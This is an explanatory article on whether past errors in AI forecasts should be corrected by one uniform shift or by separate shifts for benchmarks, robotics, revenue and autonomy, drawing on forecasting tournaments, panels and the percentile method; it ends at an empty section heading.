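# Uniform versus domain-specific adjustment of AI forecasts

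## One correction for all AI forecasts or one for each kind

AI forecasting means estimating, usually with probabilities, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date and what effects they will have. Researchers and tournament organisers have collected such forecasts for about a decade. Many of the dates have now passed, and a lot of the forecasts were wrong. Forecasters often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, while many predictions about robots, self-directed software and economic upheaval are said to have given dates that were too early.

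Anyone making a new forecast has to decide what to do about those misses. One option is a uniform shift, which moves every AI forecast in the same direction by the same amount, on the view that people underestimate AI in general. Another is to sort forecasting questions into classes, such as benchmark scores or company revenue, and apply class-specific shifts, each estimated from that class's past errors. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It bases each class's correction partly on data from all the other classes, and relies on that data less as the class's own record grows. The choice matters most for questions with no record, such as the date of human-level AI, because their correction has to be based on something other than their own past errors.

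### Forecasts, panels and benchmarks

In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, a panel of 169 people made probabilistic forecasts, which give the chance of an event instead of a flat yes or no. Some were specialists and some were superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. One question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%.

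The result alone does not prove the superforecasters wrong, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in every 43 tries. Only a run of such results over many questions is good evidence that a panel is biased in one direction.

Much of the forecasting record concerns benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, consists of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

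The time horizon is a less obvious measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it gives an 80% chance. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the system can manage, not how long the system runs. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a professional's day of work.

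Forecasters give a spread of values for a quantity like this one. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median was 24 hours, so she thought a higher figure as likely as a lower one. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, so she saw a one-in-five chance of a figure below 15 hours and the same chance of one above about 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth looked faster.

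Within weeks she thought the forecast was much too low. METR had estimated a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. METR may never be able to check this, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

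Cotra was revising her forecast because of news about what she was forecasting. Correcting a forecast for past error needs no such news. The forecaster takes old forecasts whose outcomes are known and subtracts each forecast from its outcome. The result is the signed error, which is positive where AI moved faster or further than forecast. The average signed error over many questions of one kind is the forecaster's bias on that kind, and the correction is to add an estimate of that bias to the next forecast before anyone relies on it. Correcting a forecast also differs from preparing for an early arrival as a precaution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that such preparation can be sensible even when an early arrival is unlikely.

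### The case for a single shift

The simplest argument for a uniform shift is that recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against 18 months of progress and found that nearly all had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still guessed too low, as did Todd himself, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated progress. Across its four resolved AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. If a panel has repeatedly been too low, it is natural to guess that its next forecast is too low as well.

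That guess is much stronger if the misses have a common cause that is still present. One possible cause is progress that improves many tasks at once. Todd expected four sources of progress, including larger training runs and more computation when answering, to keep producing such gains, and so far they have. A forecaster who underrates them will underestimate progress in both mathematics and programming for the same reason. A newer possible cause is AI's contribution to AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI. If so, forecasters who extend the old rate would underestimate everything that depends on the models' capabilities.

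A common cause also weakens the evidence, though. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament all depended on how well AI systems would do on demanding tests in the same few years, so they may count as one surprise rather than four. For a correction to carry over, the same cause must also affect the new question. Better models might raise every test score within months but have much less effect over the same period on the number of robots in warehouses.

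An online exchange from 2022 about unexpectedly fast progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), shows how much the wording of the lesson can matter. One commenter concluded that human-level AI would probably come sooner than expected, since the forecasts all seemed wrong in the same direction. The commenter also concluded that forecasters should rely more on general rates of technological progress, since detailed reasoning about AI kept failing.

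The two pieces of advice sound alike but can conflict. Moving the date earlier adjusts the result of the forecaster's method, while falling back on general rates mostly abandons the method. The commenter made a rough tally of how long technical grand challenges had taken and got a median of about 35 years, to be shortened somewhat because machine learning was moving fast. The forecaster's median was about 2050, 28 years away. Before that shortening, the general rate suggested a later date than the forecast, while the run of surprises suggested an earlier one. The forecaster was wary of moving far anyway, because two benchmarks were not many data points and an earlier review of AI forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had found weak signs of an error in the opposite direction.

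The two corrections now conflict more sharply. Lifland and colleagues think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027. Correcting for habitual underestimation would make that date even earlier, while relying on general rates would make it much later.

### The case for separate shifts

The objection to a uniform shift is that the direction of the error depends on what the question is about. Patel (2025) writes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict.

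His explanation is that AI companies build skills into their models one at a time, by training on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, while ordinary jobs are full of small judgements specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. Engineers could train a model to do that for her laboratory's slides, but it would not be worthwhile to do the same for every such judgement in every laboratory. He sees the same problem in robotics, where developers collect data in a thousand different homes so that robots can learn to pick up dishes.

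If Patel is right, people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate general usefulness for the same reason. Companies focus training on tasks they can score, so scores exceed the forecasts, and people then take those scores as a sign of general usefulness and expect too much of it. Raising every forecast would correct the first error and worsen the second. Older data from one Metaculus tournament offer some support for this. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that the tournament's benchmark forecasts were too low and several other kinds were too high.

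An average can hide such a split. In 2016, a survey asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts about right overall. But by then AI could write high-school essays and still could not fold laundry. A forecaster who saw only the overall verdict would have concluded that no kind of forecast needed correction.

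In the 2022 tournament, the panel that underestimated AI progress overestimated progress in climate technology. Its superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and its specialists expected $3.50; the actual cost was $7.50. Even a supporter of the uniform shift would not correct the AI and hydrogen forecasts by the same amount, so they already treat AI as a separate class. The dispute is over whether different kinds of AI forecasts need different corrections.

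The right correction also depends on who made the forecast. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that allowing six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have worked well. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, was also too optimistic at first. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. An upward adjustment would have made that forecast less accurate.

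Separate corrections have drawbacks. Each class has fewer resolved questions than the whole record, so luck affects its average more, and somebody has to decide which class a new question belongs to. A good record on one kind of question also doesn't guarantee a good record on another. Sarma and colleagues make this point about human-level AI, since a forecaster may do well on next year's test scores and badly on a distant, loosely defined event.

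### An invented example

Suppose a panel forecasts that in a year the best AI system will score 60% on a mathematics benchmark and robots will deliver 30% of a city's parcels. The actual figures turn out to be 80% and 20%, so the panel was 20 points too low on the benchmark and 10 points too high on the robots. Now suppose someone had read that people underestimate AI and had raised both forecasts by 10 points in advance.

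| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error | Forecast raised by 10 points | New signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 60% | 80% | +20 | 70% | +10 |
| Parcels delivered by robot | 30% | 20% | −10 | 40% | −20 |

The shift halves the benchmark miss and doubles the robot miss, so their total, ignoring signs, stays at 30 points. A more cautious correction might raise both forecasts by 5 points, the average signed error. Each miss would then be 15 points, and the total would still be 30.

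Whether the shift appears to work also depends on the mix of questions. With three benchmark questions like this one for every question about robots, the 10-point rise would cut the total miss from 70 points to 50 and look like a success, even though it would harm the robot forecast just as much. AI tournaments tend to include many benchmark questions because benchmarks are easy to score.

Separate shifts of +20 and −10 would make both forecasts right, but only because they come from the outcomes they are meant to predict. A real correction has to come from earlier questions and still hold for later ones, and one miss of each kind would be a poor basis for that.

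### The suspected overestimates

People who favour separate shifts usually say that four kinds of forecast need lowering: deployment (how widely firms and the public use AI), robotics, economic impact, and autonomy (how much AI agents can do without human supervision). According to Cotra, the conventional wisdom is that people underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks and overestimate its usefulness in the real world.

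Her own forecasts for 2025 erred in the opposite direction. She was too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $17 billion a year by December, and they reached about $30.5 billion. The median forecast among the 421 people who took the same survey was also too low, at $16 billion. She suspects that the starting figure supplied by the survey organisers was too low, which may explain part of the miss, but Epoch AI doubts that it explains the whole gap. The same respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. Lowering all the real-world forecasts for 2025, as the conventional wisdom suggests, would have improved the one about public opinion and made the one about revenue worse.

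Autonomy forecasts are also hard to classify. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR reported a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The forecasts again look too low, but they may not count against the claim about autonomy, because METR calculates the time horizon from a fixed set of test tasks, which makes it a benchmark too. The claim that these four kinds of forecast were too high therefore needs testing separately for each kind, against forecasts with a stated number, a date and a known outcome, before it can justify lowering any forecasts.

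## How the direction of an error is measured

Comparing whether different kinds of forecasts run low or high requires a common scale for their errors. A benchmark forecast may miss by 20 percentage points and a revenue forecast by $13 billion, and those two numbers can't be meaningfully averaged. The usual solution is to compare each outcome with the probabilities in its forecast, which works in any unit.

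### The percentile method

The method needs a forecast that spreads probability over a range of values. From that spread the analyst builds the cumulative distribution F, a function that gives, for any value, the probability the forecaster put on that value or anything lower. When the true value y comes in, the analyst looks up

u = F(y),

the percentile at which the outcome fell. If u is 0.5, the outcome matched the forecaster's median. *AI forecasting two years in* gives a simple case, a forecast from July 2022 of the best scores AI would reach on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile, so that forecast was slightly too high. The MMLU result fell at the 66th, so that one was somewhat too low.

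On some questions, a lower number means faster progress. Perplexity, for instance, measures how badly a language model predicts the next word, and it falls as models improve. For these questions, the analyst replaces u with 1 − u, so that a high percentile always means AI progressed faster than forecast.

The questions in the table below come from a tournament on AI progress that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019.

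| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Percentile, after any reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on COCO, a test of finding objects in images, June 2021 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 97 |
| Best perplexity on One Billion Word, a language test, January 2022 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 92 (reversed from 8) |
| Computation in the largest AI training run by February 2023, in petaFLOPS-days | 57,278 | 31,713 | 29 |
| New preprints on reinforcement learning, January 2021 to January 2022 | 4,015 | 3,375 | 2 |

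One percentile proves little, just as one surprising event proves little. But over many questions, if a forecaster's probabilities are right, about a tenth of outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. The outcomes' percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 1 and average about 0.5. If they cluster near 1, the forecasts were too low, and if they cluster near 0, the forecasts were too high. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which traces the method to a 1984 paper by Dawid, notes that a histogram of a biased forecaster's percentiles is usually triangular.

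According to *Forecasting* (2020), a histogram with outcomes piled up at both ends means that the forecaster's ranges were too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they were too wide. Even a perfectly flat histogram doesn't show that the forecasts were very useful. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) gives the example of a forecaster who only ever quotes the historical spread of temperatures. This forecaster's percentiles can be as even as those of an idealised weather model, even though the forecaster knows far less about tomorrow's weather.

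The percentile also doesn't measure the size of a miss, because it depends on how wide the forecast's range was. Metaculus's COCO forecast was only 1.3 points too low, but its range was so narrow that the result fell at the 97th percentile. The forecast for the largest training run was 81% too high, but its range was so wide that the outcome still fell at the 29th percentile. Percentiles can therefore show which way a set of forecasts leans, but not how far to adjust the next one.

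### The Metaculus tournament

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) applies the percentile method to the 69 tournament questions that had an unambiguous answer by June 2023. The tournament had 111 questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and offered prize money for accuracy. For each of the 69, Prieto used Metaculus's own combined forecast at the moment the question closed. Metaculus builds that forecast by giving more weight to people with better records and then making the result more extreme to offset known human biases.

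Prieto sorted the questions into four categories. The benchmark questions asked for the best score on some test by a given date. The compute questions were about hardware, such as the performance of graphics chips per dollar or the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. A third group asked how many preprints would appear in some subfield of machine learning. The economic questions were about measures such as the market value of technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500.

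| Category | Questions | Average percentile | Prieto's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | Progress underestimated |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | Slightly overestimated, but consistent with no bias |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | Overestimated |
| Paper counts | 17 | 23 | Overestimated |
| All questions | 69 | 44 | No evidence of bias |

He used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for the pooled result. The test finds the largest gap between the observed spread of percentiles and an even one, then calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that big. The largest gap was about 13 percentage points, and with 69 questions it would have had to be about 16 to be significant at the 5% level.

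Passing this test gave little reassurance, because errors in opposite directions had partly cancelled out. All eight outcomes above the 90th percentile came from benchmark questions, while 11 of the 14 outcomes below the 10th percentile came from the other three categories.

Prieto calculated a 95% confidence interval for each category's average percentile. The benchmark interval did not overlap with those for compute and paper counts, and overlapped with the economic one by two points. He also ran a regression to estimate how far each of the other averages lay below the benchmark average. All three gaps had p-values under 0.01, so chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. The evidence that benchmarks differed from the other categories is stronger than the evidence that benchmark forecasts were biased at all, because the benchmark interval, about 52 to 74, only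 just excluded 50.

Both comparisons assume that the questions are independent, but many were not. The tournament asked about COCO at three dates, and about preprints on reinforcement learning three times. The two worst misses on compute both came from a large rise in the price of graphics chips in 2021. Because of it, a dollar in January 2022 bought about a third of the performance that Metaculus had expected. The p-values therefore understate the uncertainty.

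By contrast, a quirk of the method lowered the benchmark average. On three benchmark questions nobody beat the existing record, so the outcome was the lowest value the question allowed and the percentile was 0. One of these asked for the highest score on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game, by January 2022. Metaculus had put most of its probability close to that lowest value, and its forecast earned the best accuracy score of all 69, yet a percentile of 0 made it count as an extreme overestimate. When a forecast puts a lump of probability on a single value, *Forecasting* recommends a randomised percentile, which uses a random point within the lump instead of its bottom edge. Without those three questions the benchmark average would be 69 instead of 63.

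Prieto had doubts about what his categories measured. He thought that most of the top 500 supercomputers run numerical simulations and that some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Over six months, the number of preprints may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it. When a Metaculus employee asked how much he trusted the result, Prieto said he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then. He put less weight on the other categories because they had fewer questions and because supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners had probably caused the jump in chip prices.

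He also did not expect the benchmark bias to continue unchanged, because forecasters, including him, had already become more bullish. Metaculus then opened a question on the average percentile for later benchmark questions. In its announcement, Metaculus said the average could end up below 0.5 if, for example, forecasters overreacted to Prieto's post.

The economic category has another weakness as evidence about AI's usefulness. Its two worst misses were the share price of a technology fund and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and both resolved after the stock-market slump of 2022. The only question about automation asked how far key American professions would become automated by January 2022, and it resolved at the 45th percentile, close to the median. None of the 69 questions concerned robots. The tournament is good evidence that pooling can hide differences between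 classes, but it provides little evidence about whether forecasts of deployment, robotics, economic impact and autonomy tend to be too high.

### Points, log-odds and years

Correcting a forecast requires knowing the size of past errors as well as their direction, and the size depends on the unit. Todd attributed some of his misses to not fully appreciating that a benchmark score's rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. In percentage points, the first step is 2 and the second is 10, so a forecaster who thinks in points will see slow progress at 2% and expect it to stay slow.

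Doubling can't describe changes near the top of the scale, since a score of 60% cannot double. The log-odds scale works at both ends. It replaces a score p with the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the ratio of successes to failures. The steps from 2% to 4% and from 10% to 20% are then similar, at 0.71 and 0.81, while the step from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. A rise from 96% to 98% is also 0.71, because it halves the failure rate.

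An average error can change direction depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the actual score. Suppose a forecaster expects 2% on a hard new benchmark and 60% on an older one, and the scores turn out to be 4% and 55%. The forecasts are too high by an average of 1.5 percentage points, but too low by an average of about 20% relative to the actual scores.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
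|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark | 2% | 4% | +2 | +0.71 |
| Older benchmark | 60% | 55% | −5 | −0.20 |
| Average | | | −1.5 | +0.25 |

The forecaster ran slightly high in points but slightly low in log-odds. The percentiles would be the same on both scales, which is a good reason to use them to determine the direction before choosing a unit. Log-odds have a practical advantage for correcting scores. If a panel forecast 60% and the result was 80%, adding the same 20 points to its next forecast of 90% would give an impossible 110%. Adding the same distance in log-odds gives 96%. Revenue has no upper limit, so its natural counterpart is the logarithm of the ratio of outcome to forecast.

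A third option is to measure how many years earlier or later than forecast something happened. Todd had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026, which he counts as more than three years early. Years are easy to understand and can be used for forecasts of test scores, revenue and robots alike.

Questions that ask when something will happen also bring a selection problem, because the error on a late event can't be measured until the event happens. In a 2021 review of AI questions on Metaculus, seven of 41 such questions had resolved, and six of those events had come sooner than forecast. Events that come early are the first to resolve, so this was not strong evidence of underestimation. The reviewer therefore checked how many of the 41 events should have happened by then. Eleven had been given at least a 25%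 chance, and their probabilities implied that about six or more would have happened, but only four had. By this count, the forecasters had expected slightly too much, although the sample was tiny.

Questions with a fixed deadline avoid the problem because all of them get an answer. The same review included 41 yes-or-no questions on whether some AI development would happen by a given date. Such questions have no percentile, but the analyst can add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events. The median forecasts added up to about 17.5 events, and 11 happened. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer events would be about 2.5%. The questions were probably not independent, since a slow year for AI would affect many of them at once.

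The measured error also depends on which point of the forecast the analyst compares with the outcome. Most surveys report a median. AI 2027 instead described the course of events that its authors thought most likely, which Todd notes was earlier than their median. Forecasts of dates often have a long tail of late possibilities, so an event can easily arrive after its most likely date even when the forecaster's probabilities were right. This may explain part of AI 2027's low pace multiplier, the ratio of actual to forecast speed.

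Sometimes the outcome is uncertain too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) audited the records that forecasts of AI milestones rely on and found that new versions of a benchmark sometimes use a different scale, that testing procedures change, and that many of the repeated observations come from a few sources. After Epoch AI published its comparison with a survey's forecasts, it changed the best OSWorld score for 2025 from 66.3% to 72.6%. That revision alone moved the signed error on the question by more than six points.

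### Forecasters and subjects

Even a well-measured difference in error between two classes of forecast may come from who made the forecasts rather than from their subjects. Suppose that most benchmark forecasts come from surveys of cautious academics, and most robot forecasts from speeches by company leaders. Benchmark scores might then beat the forecasts, and robots fall short of them, because the academics underrate progress in both subjects and the leaders overrate it. If so, the correction should depend on the forecaster. A benchmark forecast from a company leader would need lowering, though a correction based on subject would raise it.

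A little algebra shows what would separate the two explanations. Treat each error as a subject effect s plus a forecaster effect f. The academics' average error on benchmarks is s(benchmarks) + f(academics), and the leaders' average error on robots is s(robots) + f(leaders). Subtracting one from the other leaves both effects mixed together. If the academics forecast both subjects, the subtraction gives

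[s(benchmarks) + f(academics)] − [s(robots) + f(academics)] = s(benchmarks) − s(robots),

and their general caution drops out. For this to work, the errors must be on one scale, such as percentiles, and the academics must be equally cautious about both subjects.

Forecaster effects are large enough to cause problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) presented the first results from a standing panel that answers new questions about AI every month. The median expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies, but much more than the general public. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and when they disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

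That ordering does not hold on every question. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel when an AI system would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, so a fixed adjustment for each group would not be reliable either.

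In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, superforecasters were more conservative than specialists about technology in general, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about carbon capture. They gave a 7.2% probability to the score that AI went on to reach on MMLU, while the specialists gave it 25%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

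However, caution cannot explain why the superforecasters forecast too low on one subject and too high on the other. That part of the difference must come from the subjects or from what the superforecasters knew about them. The specialists' errors are harder to compare across subjects because the AI and climate specialists were different people.

Prieto's comparison has the advantage of staying within AI. It is also less exposed to this problem than most, because one website's community answered the questions in all four categories. The crowd still varied between questions, from about 25 to 100 forecasters.

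The direction of Todd's errors seems to vary by subject. His forecasts for FrontierMath and for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, were both far too low. He thinks his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, and he was right to expect little effect on employment by now. Superforecasters, however, forecast too little revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's account the two companies had passed that by July. Whether revenue forecasts run high or low may therefore depend on who makes them.

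The most useful evidence would come from many people who each forecast several kinds of AI question, with stated probabilities and dates. Speeches by company leaders rarely qualify, because a promise that something will happen within six months has no median or percentiles to check. The LEAP panel comes closest, with surveys that have covered AI capabilities, robotics and the economic effects of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a LEAP survey in which the same panellists forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro and the share of new hires at 15 large technology companies who would have no more than a year's experience. Once the 2026 figures for both are in, an analyst can compare each person's percentile on one question with their percentile on the other. The comparison should include only people who answered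 both questions, because people drop in and out of such panels.

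## The record on benchmarks and mathematics

### The 2021 contest

The belief that people underestimate AI on tests comes in large part from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ran in 2021. His research group had recently released MATH, a test that looked very hard. The best model got about 7%, while computer science undergraduates got between 40% and 90%. According to Planned Obsolescence, scores rose so slowly with model size that the test's creators thought substantial progress would need better algorithms. At least one person told the group that the test was pointless because it was too far beyond what AI could do.

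Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and put up $5,000 in prizes for each question. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first set of forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%, and the best score on MMLU was 68%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Both scores were far out in the upper tails of the forecasts. Scores on a video-recognition test also rose somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on the fourth benchmark, which measures how well a model recognises images altered to fool it.

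The MATH error depended heavily on timing. The contest's rules, given in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, defined the result as the best score any paper or AI company had reported by the deadline. Google reported its 50.3% on the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as slightly too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score of 50% until about 2025, so they had underestimated progress either way.

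Hypermind's website also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, a participant who later co-wrote AI 2027, thought this might explain his miss on MMLU but not the one on MATH, where he was about 90% confident that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit. Google's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

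After Google's result, some forecasters did much better. Steinhardt forecast the June 2023 scores in July 2022, and the best scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts. Correcting a good forecast for the previous year's error would have made it worse. Hypermind's first MATH forecast was 1.94 too low on the log-odds scale, and adding 1.94 to a forecast of 70% raises it to 94%.

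The Hypermind forecasters, however, underestimated MMLU performance by a wide margin for a second time, so their MMLU forecasts still needed a large upward correction. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt thought that combining two existing techniques would already give 74.2%.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a tournament on threats to humanity, ran from June to October 2022, opening in the same month as Google's MATH result. Participants worked on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another where they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI's performance on demanding tests, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to each actual outcome.

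| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, but their forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too optimistic. The specialists gave the actual result a higher probability than the other group did on all four AI questions.

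Out-of-date information partly explains the superforecasters' poor forecasts on the MATH benchmark. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%, barely above the score Google had just reported, though they raised it later. *AI forecasting two years in* suggests that the specialists may have done better simply because they had heard of Google's result in time.

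Specialists had an advantage on AI, but across all 38 questions in the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields. Accuracy on these questions also was not correlated with any particular view about long-term risks, so the results are little help in deciding whose forecasts of distant AI developments to trust.

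### FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro

More recent evidence comes from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. In mid-2025 it asked panellists to forecast the best score on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, which range from advanced undergraduate problems to ones that need a specialist. The panellists knew the record was 19%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters gave figures similar to the experts'.

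| | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Median member of the public | 27% | 38% | 50% |
| Best score so far | 40.7% | 94% (September 2026) | |

At the end of 2025, the median expert forecast was about 10 points too low, a modest miss. Each expert had also named a score they gave AI a 25% chance of beating, and the median of those scores was 41.3%, just above the actual result.

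Over the next nine months, scores rose much faster than the experts had forecast. Todd reports a score of 94% for September 2026, which is well above the experts' median for the end of 2027. It is also slightly above 93%, the score that the typical expert gave AI a one-in-four chance of beating by the end of 2030.

Changes to the test may account for some of that rise. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the original problems and issued a corrected version, on which every model's score went up. The panel made its forecasts before the correction, and the 94% came after it. The 2025 comparison does not have this problem.

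The 421 people whose survey answers Epoch AI reviewed also forecast this score for the same date, and their median of 40% was almost exactly right. They were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They also started from a higher figure, since their survey quoted a score of about 25% from OpenAI's testing of its model o3, while LEAP quoted 19% from Epoch AI's testing of a different model.

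Accuracy also depended on when people answered, because OpenAI announced o3's score while the survey was open. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast before the announcement was so low that o3 had beaten it by the end of 2024, a year early. Epoch AI found that the median after the announcement was about 10% too high.

LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, proved wrong sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on its hardest problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median forecast.

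That score came from only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. A model with an independent 20% chance on each problem would solve five or more about one time in six. The question also counts the best score by any model, so lucky results can only push the outcome up. But Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems. A model with the same 20% chance would solve that many less than once in 200 tries.

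### Forecasts that were close or too high

The survey of 421 people covered five benchmarks, and the median forecast was clearly too low on only two of them. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, the median forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. On OSWorld, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The median forecast was close on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

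On the log-odds scale, this group's average signed error across the four benchmarks scored in percentages was about +0.27, mostly because of Cybench. The LEAP experts' error on FrontierMath for the end of 2025 was +0.42, and Hypermind's first error on MATH was +1.94. All three panels forecast too low, but a correction that suited one would have been badly wrong for another.

Some of the 421 forecasters also gave 80% intervals, ranges meant to contain the result four times out of five. Epoch AI published the share of intervals that contained the result for each question. That share averaged 81% over the five benchmarks, so these forecasters' confidence was about right on average. Only about 130 to 150 forecasters gave a usable interval for each benchmark, so they may not represent the whole group.

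A model can also rank differently on different kinds of test. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. The size of the 2026 error on FrontierMath is therefore a poor guide to how much to adjust forecasts for programming tests.

### Famous open problems

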